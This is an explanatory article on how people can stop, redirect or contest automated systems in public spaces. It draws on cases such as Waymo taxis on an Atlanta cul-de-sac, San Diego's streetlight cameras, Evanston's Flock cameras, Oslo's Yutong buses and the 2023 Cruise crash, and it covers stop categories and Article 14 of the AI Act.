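# Human override of intelligent systems in public spaces: is an on-off switch enough?

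## Stopping, redirecting and questioning a machine in a shared space

A public-space system is a networked system that senses, decides and acts in a shared place, such as a street, station or public building, with little or no human input from moment to moment. Common examples are driverless taxis, adaptive traffic signals, building controls and cameras with image analysis. Human override covers the ways people can stop, redirect or correct these systems. Engineers, regulators and residents disagree about how much control people need over them and whether an on-off switch would provide it.

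In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead end in north-west Atlanta, told the television station WSB-TV that empty driverless taxis run by Waymo kept driving in, circling the cul-de-sac and leaving again. One neighbour said 50 came between six and seven in the morning, around the time children were getting on the school bus. The residents had no driver to wave down. One of them put a child-shaped warning sign in the road, which kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in the street, unable to turn around.

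The neighbours said they had contacted Waymo and received no reply, so they tried their city council member, other representatives and the state transport department. They made the modest request that cars with nobody to pick up stay on the main roads, but they had no way to give the cars that instruction. Waymo later told reporters that it had dealt with the routing. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* adds the company's explanation that its cars wait in busy areas to meet demand quickly, though Waymo did not say what had sent them to this street. The count of 50 is one resident's estimate. Videos show more than a dozen cars, and a WSB-TV crew that visited in mid-morning saw one, with a person in the driver's seat.

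The warning sign worked as an improvised off switch, and the moving cars stopped in a row. A proper off switch would have done much the same unless it also gave the cars somewhere to go.

### What a public place changes

Someone who switches off a lawnmower usually owns it, can see what it is doing and is the only person who has to live with the uncut grass. None of this was true on Battleview Drive. The cars affected the whole street, and neither the residents nor anyone else at the kerb had agreed to the kind of terms that riders accept when they open an account.

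The cars were also networked. Instructions to the whole fleet probably sent them there, so a button on a car door would have stopped that car but not the next one to arrive. Riekki and Mämmelä (2021), in *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World*, expect such arrangements to spread. They describe a large number of connected devices forming one platform, where many intelligent systems run side by side and share limited resources. A control on one device may then not affect the system that made the decision.

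Changing a shared machine also shifts burdens from some people to others. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) simulated a small grid of junctions whose signals favoured the flow of traffic, and switched them to a plan with a walk phase in every cycle when certain measures of harm crossed a limit. The median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the mean delay for vehicles rose by 6.0 seconds. Because the data are synthetic, the figures indicate the direction of the trade-off better than its size in a real city. Many people would accept that trade-off, but real drivers would have had no more say in it than pedestrians had in the original setting.

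People may need to override a system even when it isn't broken. Riekki and Mämmelä list breakdowns among the reasons for manual control, such as failed parts and sensors that contradict one another, but they also include systems that work exactly as intended from a wrong design and systems that have learned a flawed behaviour. Even without flaws, they write, automation can produce dangerous or surprising situations. Battleview Drive may be an example of this, since sending idle cars to wait near likely customers is a reasonable policy in general but a poor one for a dead end full of children.

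Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied the people around public machines, but mostly for other purposes. *Seven HCI Grand Challenges* (Stephanidis, Salvendy and colleagues, 2019) treats how an interactive system can attract and engage passers-by as a major question. The residents in Atlanta had the reverse problem. Some of the advice still applies, including that a system in a public place should quickly make clear who is in control of it. Public encounters are also short, and people differ widely in age, background and familiarity with technology, so a control has to work immediately for someone who has never seen it before.

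### The parties

The operator runs the system day to day and may be, for example, a city department or a robotaxi company. The vendor built or supplies the system and may keep remote access to it. One company can be both, and outsiders can't always tell which company does what. Riders in Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber. *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) quotes Waymo saying it worked with its "fleet partner" on the routing, so at least two organisations were involved in what a resident saw as one car.

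Public authorities license, buy or regulate these systems. The authority that receives complaints may have no power over the system, and the Atlanta residents went to at least three offices with theirs. Emergency responders (police, fire and ambulance crews) have a narrower and more urgent interest, usually in getting a machine out of the way. A user, such as a taxi passenger, has chosen to use the service. A passer-by is affected by the system but is neither its customer nor its operator. People waiting at a traffic signal use it in the everyday sense, but they cannot choose a different one, so for most purposes they are passers-by.

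### A taxi, a traffic signal and a camera

Operators, police and passengers can all stop a driverless taxi. The operator can stop a whole fleet. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported in November that the company had paused its freeway driving across the United States after a ban in California, although three of the five areas where its cars used freeways are in other states. Police can block a car with their own vehicles. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes highway patrol officers in California holding back traffic on 6 November while they cleared debris. When a Waymo edged towards an opening beside them, the officers closed it and the car moved back into the stopped lane. A passenger can normally end the ride early.

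Far fewer people can redirect the car. A passenger can choose another destination, but the operator routes empty cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then took the matter up with the state. Even the mayor had little control over the cars' routing. The same article describes a passenger left helpless while vandals attacked the car, a situation in which a stop button is of little use because the passenger needs the car to leave.

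Passers-by can stand in the way or complain. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a driver who says she sat behind two motionless Waymos through ten green lights before she called 911. The cars had already stopped, and she had no way to make them go. She captioned her video "Who can I yell at because what?" The video is the only evidence, and she describes her channel as partly skits, so the details should be treated with some caution.

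An adaptive traffic signal uses detectors to adjust green time as traffic changes. The city's traffic engineers can pause the adaptive program and put the junction on a fixed timetable, and in many American cities a police officer can open a panel on the roadside cabinet and work the lights by hand. Some fire engines carry equipment that triggers a green light as they approach, which redirects the signal for a minute or so. Lasting changes, such as giving more weight to people on foot, have to be made by the engineers and sometimes the vendor. A pedestrian who presses the crossing button only makes a request, which the controller fits into the cycle. Mushkani gives the example of automated signals that lengthen the wait near a centre for older people. People waiting there can write to the city but have few other options.

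Software behind a street camera may count people, read number plates or send an alert when someone leaves a bag on the pavement. The camera looks the same whether or not this analysis is running, so people in view may not know that there is anything to stop. Stephanidis and colleagues observe that when computers disappear into their surroundings, people are often no longer fully aware of their options for interacting with them. The people in view cannot stop or redirect the system themselves. The operator, often a police force or a city department, can switch the analysis off, but the camera may go on recording, and this does not recall an alert that has already reached a patrol. The operator can also redirect the system by masking a doorway from view or raising the threshold for an alert, and a vendor with remote access may be able to replace the model.

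### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A command that ends the system's automated activity, by a button, a remote command or an automatic trigger | The operator remotely ends a taxi's trip |
| Safe state | A condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm | The taxi stands in a parking bay, clear of traffic |
| Fallback | A simpler mode of operation, which the operator has tested beforehand and which replaces the automated policy during a pause | The signal runs a fixed-time plan with a walk phase in every cycle |
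| Override | Any human act that replaces the system's decision with another, including a stop | A police officer works the signal by hand |
| Intervention | A temporary override, after which the system returns to normal operation | A fire engine calls up a green light, and the usual program then resumes |
| Reconfiguration | A lasting change to the system's rules, thresholds, data or model | The operator changes the routing so that empty taxis avoid a dead end |
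| Contestability | The quality of a system that lets people dispute its behaviour and get an answer that can change it | A resident objects that a camera covers her front door, and an official who can mask the view has to reply |

A stop is an override only if a person commands it. When a system stops automatically because a sensor has failed, nobody has replaced its decision with their own. Stopping a machine also does not always put it in a safe state. The Waymos that ran out of power in the Presidio had stopped, but someone still had to tow them away.

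The distinction between intervention and reconfiguration comes from *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017), which uses the example of a commuter in an automated car. Taking another road this morning is an intervention, while telling the car that the workplace has moved is a configuration, and the car's software has to identify which of the two the person means. Schmidt and Herrmann add that repeated interventions can be a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. If the neighbours on Battleview Drive had been able to turn the cars away, they would have had to do it again the next morning, until somebody changed the routing.

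Contestability requires more than a place to complain. The Atlanta residents had several, and the routing changed, but they said Waymo had not answered them, and the company explained itself in statements to the press. Someone with the same problem on another street, without television coverage, could not count on the same result.

### Four answers

People who design, regulate and study these systems give four broad answers to the question of how much control is enough, and some give more than one.

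On the simplest view, a dependable stop is enough. Industrial machinery has long had emergency stops, and standards define how they should work. The EU's AI Act, as Mushkani summarises it, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to bring them to a stop in a safe state. A stop is easy to understand and an inspector can test it, which is less true of more elaborate controls.

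Schmidt and Herrmann think users need graded controls, because an on-off switch doesn't let people make most of the changes they want. They point to truck drivers who switch off automatic distance braking, forget to switch it back on and regularly cause motorway accidents. A control that altered the braking temporarily and then restored it would rely less on the driver's memory.

A third group wants the public to have authority over the system as well, since better controls do not determine who may use them. Mushkani proposes a right to override for city officials and civic boards. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls for democratic authorisation and minimum procedures before a city commissions such a system, so that the vendor's standards do not become the city's by default. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) ties residents' entitlements to official duties, and those duties to documents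 people can use to challenge a decision.

The last answer is that human override is often less effective than it looks, so designers must build safety in beforehand. Schmidt and Herrmann themselves accept that people struggle to watch an automatic system for a long time and then react in a crisis. Stephanidis and colleagues pass on a recommendation that advanced systems be "safe-by-design", but warn that existing software tests are inadequate for autonomous systems, whose behaviour depends partly on what they have learned.

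## Finding out who really holds the switch

United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a UN-backed initiative, advises cities on keeping control of the AI they run. Its *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* lists "the right and the capability to switch off AI systems" as one of six mechanisms that cities "can adopt" to preserve human autonomy. This is milder than the EU's AI Act, which requires a stop for high-risk systems.

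A city can have the legal right to switch a system off without the ability to do it, or the reverse. A council may be entitled to end a camera programme but have no engineer who can do it, while a vendor's technician may be able to turn off all of a city's cameras from a laptop without the right to do so. Neither the right nor the ability is much use if the city doesn't know anything is wrong, a problem U4SSC covers only indirectly, by advising cities to specify beforehand when people will step in. Officials in San Diego, Evanston and Oslo all had trouble with at least one of the three (right, ability or awareness), and only those in Oslo looked for the problem before they needed the switch.

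### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego began installing 3,200 networked streetlights with cameras in 2017. Cities Today puts the cost at $30 million and lists the stated aims as saving energy and money and improving parking and traffic management. According to California Insider, nobody told the police about the surveillance capabilities at first, and the department started using them in August 2018. Police later used the video more than 400 times in investigations. In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"* reports that in summer 2020 they used it to investigate people at Black Lives Matter demonstrations, despite assurances that the city would use the technology only for serious offences.

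In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the city had an ordinance on surveillance technology. Techwire notes that only days earlier the city had suggested giving the police full control of the cameras. Nobody seems to have questioned his authority to give the order, but In These Times reports that his staff could not carry it out. General Electric had sold the technology to Ubicquia, a Florida company.

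The city's contract with Ubicquia had expired in June, and the company had already turned the sensors off until the two sides could agree a new one. Cities Today reported at the time that Ubicquia was still supplying police with footage of serious or violent incidents. Gov1's *Mayor orders San Diego's Smart Streetlights turned off* adds that the city had gone months without collecting mobility or environmental data. The company had therefore cut off the data that had justified the purchase while still providing the police footage that people were protesting about.

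The order was also less clear than the headlines. NBC 7 San Diego's *Video From Smart Streetlights Goes Dark* quotes the mayor's office as telling staff to "completely turn off access to video footage". A camera can keep recording after its owner blocks access to the footage. Later accounts disagree about what happened to the hardware. California Insider reports that switching the original cameras off disabled them permanently, while 23ABC reports that police could still download footage by hand with a warrant. Residents would have had trouble finding out whether the camera outside was still working.

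The shutdown lasted nearly three years. The city passed its surveillance rules, and in August 2023 the council approved cameras and licence-plate readers on 500 streetlights, over the objections of many of the same activists (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). Mayor Todd Gloria signed the measure that November (City of San Diego, *Mayor Gloria Signs Smart Streetlights, New Safe Sidewalk Program into Law*, 2023).

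### Evanston's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety supplies police departments with cameras that read license plates, and its network lets departments search one another's records. Evanston, a suburb north of Chicago, had 19 of these cameras and learned from a state audit that outsiders were using them. Fortune (2026) reports that Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state under a "pilot program" that violated state law.

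On 26 August 2025 the city deactivated all 19 cameras and gave Flock notice that the contract would end a month later, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). The notice cites Flock's admission that it had not set up separate permissions to keep the federal pilot within local rules. During that month Evanston's police could still search data from other departments' cameras, even though the city had stopped contributing to the network.

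Techdirt's *Cities Shut Down Flock Camera Networks Following Improper Access By Federal Agencies* reports that Flock put all of its stationary cameras back up in September, apparently without authorisation, after they had been removed. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist order on 23 September and covered the cameras while it waited for Flock to take them down again. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* shows one on Emerson Street covered in black plastic taped to the pole.

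Ban the Cams' *Evanston orders Flock to remove reinstalled cameras* (2025) cites an analysis of Flock's public data portal suggesting that some cameras kept collecting data after the earlier deactivation. Ban the Cams campaigns against such cameras and the evidence is indirect, so the claim may be wrong. The plastic made this matter much less, because a camera with a covered lens can't record the street even if it is still on. Flock's cameras can also run on solar panels, so a city may have no mains supply to cut.

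The city's legal right to end the arrangement was also in dispute. Stop Flock's *City of Evanston*, from another campaign, quotes the city as saying the breach was "material, intentional, and cannot be cured". The city probably chose those words because many contracts give a supplier time to fix a breach before the customer can leave. Flock challenged the termination and disputed the audit. The two sides were still in talks on 30 September, according to Ban the Cams' *Flock contract termination talks persist after cameras reinstalled, city orders cease-and-desist* (2025). The clearest result by then was that the cameras' view was blocked.

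What happened in Evanston also happened in Grass Valley, California. Police there ended their contract in mid-August and later found that Flock had reinstalled and serviced some of the cameras without permission, TechRadar reports. Flock confirmed to the television station Fox40 that it had put cameras back.

Other police departments kept their cameras but didn't know who was searching the data. According to Fortune, auditors in Oxnard, California, found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query" that opened the police department's data to agencies outside the state, despite the department's security settings and without its knowledge or approval. Police in Lynnwood, Washington, found a similar feature shortly after their system went live, and Flock helped them disable it. Lynnwood had the right to refuse the feature from the start, and disabling it seems to have been easy enough once the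 police knew about it.

### Oslo's buses

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, asked whether someone else could switch off its vehicles. Its buses have human drivers, so they aren't public-space systems in the strict sense, but a vendor's remote access raises the same problem for a driverless vehicle. The answer matters for a large part of the fleet, since 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses come from China, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

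In 2025 Ruter tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. The updates came through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, which ruled out one of the fears behind the test.

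Yutong denies that anyone can manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This does not fully address Ruter's concern about the power supply, since a bus without power stops whatever state its brakes are in. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company adds that remote updates are limited to comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and require the operator's explicit approval. If that is right, the connection Ruter found may be unable to carry a harmful command. Ruter found a possible route for a shutdown but did not report that one had happened. In Denmark, the national agency for civil security told the transport authority Movia that it knew of no case of anyone deactivating an electric bus, according to a paper from Københavns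 Kommune, the city of Copenhagen.

Ruter was optimistic about a remedy because the bus had only one connection between the outside world and its critical functions. An operator could therefore isolate the bus easily, or delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. Some people took this to mean that a mechanic only had to remove the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, objected that the test had never demonstrated this, and their objection carries some weight because Arild Tjomsland had helped to carry out the test. The testers had only suggested disconnecting the whole communications module as a possible measure. A modern vehicle may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links, and a SIM built into a chip can be hard to find. Updates are difficult for anyone but the manufacturer to inspect, because the manufacturer encrypts them and treats them as its intellectual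 property.

Nobody knows yet how well the buses would run without a connection. In May 2026, Norway's transport ministry instructed the road administration to study whether buses can operate offline over time and what would follow if they did (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026). The results are due by 1 February 2027. England's roughly 600 Yutong buses already do without remote updates. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told Parliament that operators install the updates in a workshop or garage (Transport Committee, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026).

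An operator that cuts off the vendor loses remote diagnostics, which let it fix a part before it fails, and over-the-air updates, which repair faults without taking a bus out of service. Breivik and Tjomsland accept both benefits but worry that the same remote access leaves the operator with less and less idea of what the vehicle can do, and that driver-assistance systems will add another layer of software that only the manufacturer controls. Ruter compares its current buses to a car from 2016 and wants protections in place before later models become harder to isolate.

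Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) describes vendor access as a weakness of modern buses from any country. The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch a cyberattack on Chinese-made vehicles, and is more worried about relying too heavily on a few suppliers. The road administration expects that, without new measures, about 60% of buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation by 2033. Trouble at one supplier could then take a large share of the fleet off the road. The Norwegian government has not banned Chinese buses, but the ministry has proposed guidance on buying from several manufacturers and countries, with consultation open until November 2026.

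### Smart intersections in four college towns

In *Slow-governance in smart cities*, Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023) studied a more ordinary kind of purchase, the smart intersections near four American universities. These combine sensors, cameras, warning lights and adaptive signals in different ways, and the study focuses on how they are used to protect pedestrians. The researchers gathered 253 documents and 62 news articles published over 15 years. They coded the material in three rounds, starting from an established set of questions about how communities govern shared information, and compared who made the decisions, who could see the data and what became of each project.

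In College Station, Texas, the buyers of responsive traffic lights paid more attention to keeping up with other towns than to how people there travel. Vendors promoted the technology as a way to protect pedestrians. The default settings held traffic for pedestrians who often weren't there, so queues built up and people complained. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute eventually disabled some of the responsive features and returned the lights to a normal pattern that favours drivers. The institute and its industry partners still collect and analyse the data, although anyone who noticed the change might reasonably have thought the experiment was over.

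College Park, Maryland, kept its system despite similar frustration. Pedestrian safety improved more than planners had expected, but many drivers took detours, and Sanfilippo and Frischmann suspect that the town could have gained the same benefit by limiting through traffic, without collecting data. Princeton, New Jersey, acted after a series of collisions, then revised its system through several rounds of public comment. One revision scaled back automated ticketing, which had relied on footage shared with the police. Madison, Wisconsin, moved much more slowly. The city and the university spent over a decade on surveys, town hall meetings and referendums before investing heavily, and residents and student representatives sat on a committee.

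Sanfilippo and Frischmann conclude that early public involvement helped Madison's project and that repeated revision rescued Princeton's, while the two projects that grew out of research gave the public no say and too little notice. That seems plausible, but the study covers only four towns, which differed in many other ways. It also relies on public records, so it may miss questions that a project dealt with in private. And it judges success largely by satisfaction, which favours the majority. In College Station, the unhappy majority travelled by car, and people on foot lost some protection when the institute turned the features off.

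The study is stronger on who has access to the data. In College Station, the institute, the university, the city, the federal transport department and seven industry partners could see it. In College Park, only the university and its traffic laboratory could. The city is not listed, although the intersections are on its streets.

### Contract terms

San Diego's experience suggests that the end of a contract can weaken the customer more than the vendor. When the agreement expired, the city lost its traffic data, while Ubicquia could still run the cameras. A buyer can avoid some of this by settling the exit terms in the original contract. The contract should let the buyer order a shutdown without the vendor's consent, set a deadline for the vendor to remove its equipment and its own access, and forbid the vendor to reinstall anything without written permission. The same terms need to bind any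 company that later buys the technology, as Ubicquia did from General Electric.

A buyer who leaves a contract without such terms may face a large bill. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Leverandør krever halv milliard av Unibuss etter omstridt bussbytte* reports that the Oslo bus company Unibuss replaced planned Chinese buses, made by CRRC, with Polish ones after Ruter raised concerns about human rights and national security. Although Unibuss had not received the Chinese buses, the supplier is claiming up to 585 million kroner in lost profit and service income. Unibuss disputes the claim, and Ruter denies having asked for the change.

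Public buyers often have more room to set terms than they use. The Norwegian ministry notes that counties could already impose security requirements under procurement law when buying bus services, but seldom did. An amendment in force since July 2026 states this power explicitly but does not expand it. Movia, the Danish authority, says it will seek clearer terms on remote access, software updates and security incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

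### A checklist for buyers and auditors

Movia's plan followed a review by the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong scored 100% for documented compliance on software updates, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Such a review can reveal that a vendor has no policy on remote access, but it is unlikely to reveal an extra modem in a bus from a vendor with a good policy. Ruter's test took more effort but provided direct evidence about a particular bus.

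An auditor should therefore try each item below on at least one device, preferably before the buyer signs. For each item, the auditor can also ask, as Sanfilippo and Frischmann suggest, when the technology is "truly inert" rather than apparently passive but still working.

| Item | What to find out | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | What feeds the device, and what else runs off the same circuit? A camera on a lamp post may share the lamp's supply. | Cut the power to one unit. Note what else goes dark and whether a battery or solar panel keeps the unit running. |
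| Network access | By which routes can someone outside reach the device, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite and any built-in SIM? | Block the known routes, look for traffic that still gets through, and see how long the device works offline. |
| Credentials | Who can log in, change settings or restart the system, and who can cancel those permissions? | Cancel the vendor's access, then ask the vendor to try to get in. Repeat the exercise when the usual administrator is on holiday. |
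| Contract terms | Can the buyer order a stop alone? What may the vendor still do after a breach, after expiry or during a dispute? | Read the clauses on termination, removal, reinstallation and sale of the vendor's business. Work out what each would cost on the day. |
| Data already collected | Who holds copies, who can search them, and when must the holders delete them? | Compare the log of outside searches with the sharing settings. After a test stop, look for records with a later time on them. |
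| What else stops | Which services depend on the system, and what replaces them? Police may rely on footage that the traffic department no longer wants. | Stop the system at a quiet hour and ask each department what it lost. |
| Who hears about it | Who needs to know before a stop? Who tells the buyer when the vendor adds a feature or lets in another agency? | Get names and telephone numbers from both sides, and ring them. Decide whether residents need a public notice as well. |

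## Deciding what a stop must do

Once a city has found a system's switch, it still has to decide what should happen when someone uses it. Industrial engineers long ago settled on a large red button that stops the whole machine. That approach also works well in many public places, but not where stopping the system would put someone in danger.

### The case for a plain switch

A plain switch is quick to use. Someone who sees a scarf going into an escalator has a second or two, which is long enough to hit a button but not to read a menu. They also don't have to work out first whether the fault lies in the steps, the motor or the scarf. With software that learned its behaviour from data, even the vendor may need weeks to find out what went wrong, and a switch lets people stop the system before they investigate.

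Frightened strangers can also use an emergency stop. Under the design rules summarised by Leuze, which sells industrial safety equipment, people must recognise the device without thinking, so it is red on a yellow background and should carry no text. The colours are the same across machines, so someone who has seen one emergency stop can find another.

An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, timing the stop and measuring how far the machine travels. More elaborate controls take far more work to test, since five two-position settings already give 32 combinations. Engineers can also wire the switch so that a broken wire stops the machine. In the usual design, current flows through the closed switch while the machine runs, and a break in the wire cuts that current just as pressing the button does. The circuit does not have to depend on the software that controls the machine.

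Engineers treat the emergency stop button as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a "complementary protective measure" and not a primary way to reduce risk. Guards and automatic cut-outs come first because they work without anyone's help. With a button, someone has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and an injury may happen first.

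### Three ways to stop a machine

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) sets out the principles of the emergency stop in ISO 13850. The standard covers all machines, whatever their energy source, except hand-held and hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It gives no rules for reversing a movement, although an emergency stop may include reversal, and someone with a hand caught between rollers may need that more than the stop.

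A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Example in a public place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the motors at once | An escalator's motor loses power and a brake brings the steps to rest |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, and the power goes off once it is still | A driverless airport train slows smoothly, because its passengers are standing, and then loses power to its motors |
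| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | A delivery robot waits on a sloping pavement, and its motors hold it in place |

Category 2 does not qualify as an emergency stop because it leaves the motors powered, so the machine can start again. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that designers choose the category from a risk assessment of the machine. One machine may need more than one category. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes a mill that rolls metal sheet under high tension. A category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, while a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. But the article recommends category 0 in a fire, because people need to get out immediately.

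The categories suit machines whose own movement is the danger. A traffic signal has no moving parts that could hurt anyone, but cutting its power removes what keeps cars at the junction apart while they are still moving. A signal therefore needs a fallback as well as a stop.

### When stopping is the hazard

A taxi that halts on a level crossing is in the path of the next train. A metro train that halts in a smoky tunnel keeps its passengers in the smoke, so on many metros the train continues to the next station after a passenger pulls the alarm. A power-operated gate should open if the power fails during a fire, so that people can get out, but its owner wants it to stay shut if the power fails during a break-in. Engineers call these designs fail-safe and fail-secure, and they have to choose one before they know which emergency will happen.

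The effect of a stop also depends on how many vehicles stop at once. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but dozens can keep a fire engine from reaching a house or, as in San Francisco's power cut, clog junctions across a city.

Designers of driverless cars therefore tend to aim for a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, rather than just stopping the car where it is. The car may have to keep driving to reach this state, for example to pull over to the side of the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car kept driving to pull over while a person was underneath it.

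### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, filed the main account of the crash with California's utilities regulator. The account comprises a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from the same documents and advises readers to assume that those documents present the company as favorably as possible.

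On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green and both set off. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
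| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph without braking. Its driver later flees |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | **First stop.** The car stands still for less than a tenth of a second |
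| 1.83 | **Pull-over.** The car moves off again with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car's first stop was the right response, though it came too late to prevent the collision. The pull-over that followed added to the pedestrian's injuries. The software chose its response based partly on the point of impact. The car was meant to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed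 towards the next lane. The software therefore located her at the car's side. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected that spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

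Exponent thinks that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the collision, and that the car might not have been able to either. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's own calculation that braking when the pedestrian landed in the lane would have avoided contact. Koopman also argues that the car should have slowed down when she was struck a few feet away. The case against the pull-over doesn't depend on who is right.

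Koopman objects to the phrase "minimal risk condition" because a car can satisfy it without minimising anyone's risk. He suggests that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be under the car. He also suggests that it wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks a lane. He suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to get them moving quickly. That is plausible, though neither commissioned report examines the company's wider safety practices.

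The crash partly supports a plain on-off switch, since a car that stayed where it first stopped would have dragged nobody. But a button would not have helped, because nobody could have pressed it in the twentieth of a second before the car moved again. Rescuers who arrived eight minutes after the crash did need to hold the car still, and they used its communication link to ask remote staff to keep it in place.

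Cruise kept its other cars on the road, although they had the same software, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks later. The department said that Cruise had not told it about the pull-over at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show officials the full video but that connection problems probably disrupted it, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The regulator could stop the whole fleet, but for part of those three weeks it did not know about the dragging, which gave it a reason to do so.

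### Automatic off switches

When people have no time to act, an automatic switch can stop the system for them. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, calls this an "automated off switch" and gives the example of stock exchanges, whose computers suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. People exercise control beforehand, when they set the limits and approve the system for use.

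According to McDermid, a person overriding a system needs enough time to understand what it is about to do, the skill to intervene, and a source of knowledge other than the system. A judge given a computer's recommendation for a prison sentence, for example, can consult case law, but an operator who has only the system's own screen to go on may end up clicking "OK" every time. In that case, he argues, the system needs about as much proof of safety as one with no human in charge.

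An automated off switch is appropriate when shutting the system down is harmless. Before relying on one, its designers have to show:

- that it reliably detects when the system is about to leave the bounds of acceptable behaviour, in every situation in which people will use it
- that it acts fast enough to prevent harm
- that the shutdown is itself safe and secure.

This becomes harder when the system learns in operation, because its behaviour may move away from what the designers tested.

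The proof is harder still if a system has to keep working until it reaches what McDermid calls a minimum risk state, because the designers must show that it can operate safely while something, possibly the AI itself, is faulty. A car may need to do this for less than a minute, but a ship may need several days to reach port, although it could also stay where it is and wait for a rescue crew.

The Cruise car had a check of this sort, a comparison of wheel speeds, which ended the pull-over. Without it, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. By McDermid's standards the check detected the problem but was too slow, since it acted about four seconds after the car moved off and the car took another three seconds to stop. The check also detected only that the car was not moving properly, and nothing in the system detected that there was a person underneath.

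### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state, as quoted in *Article 14 human oversight*. The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each system.

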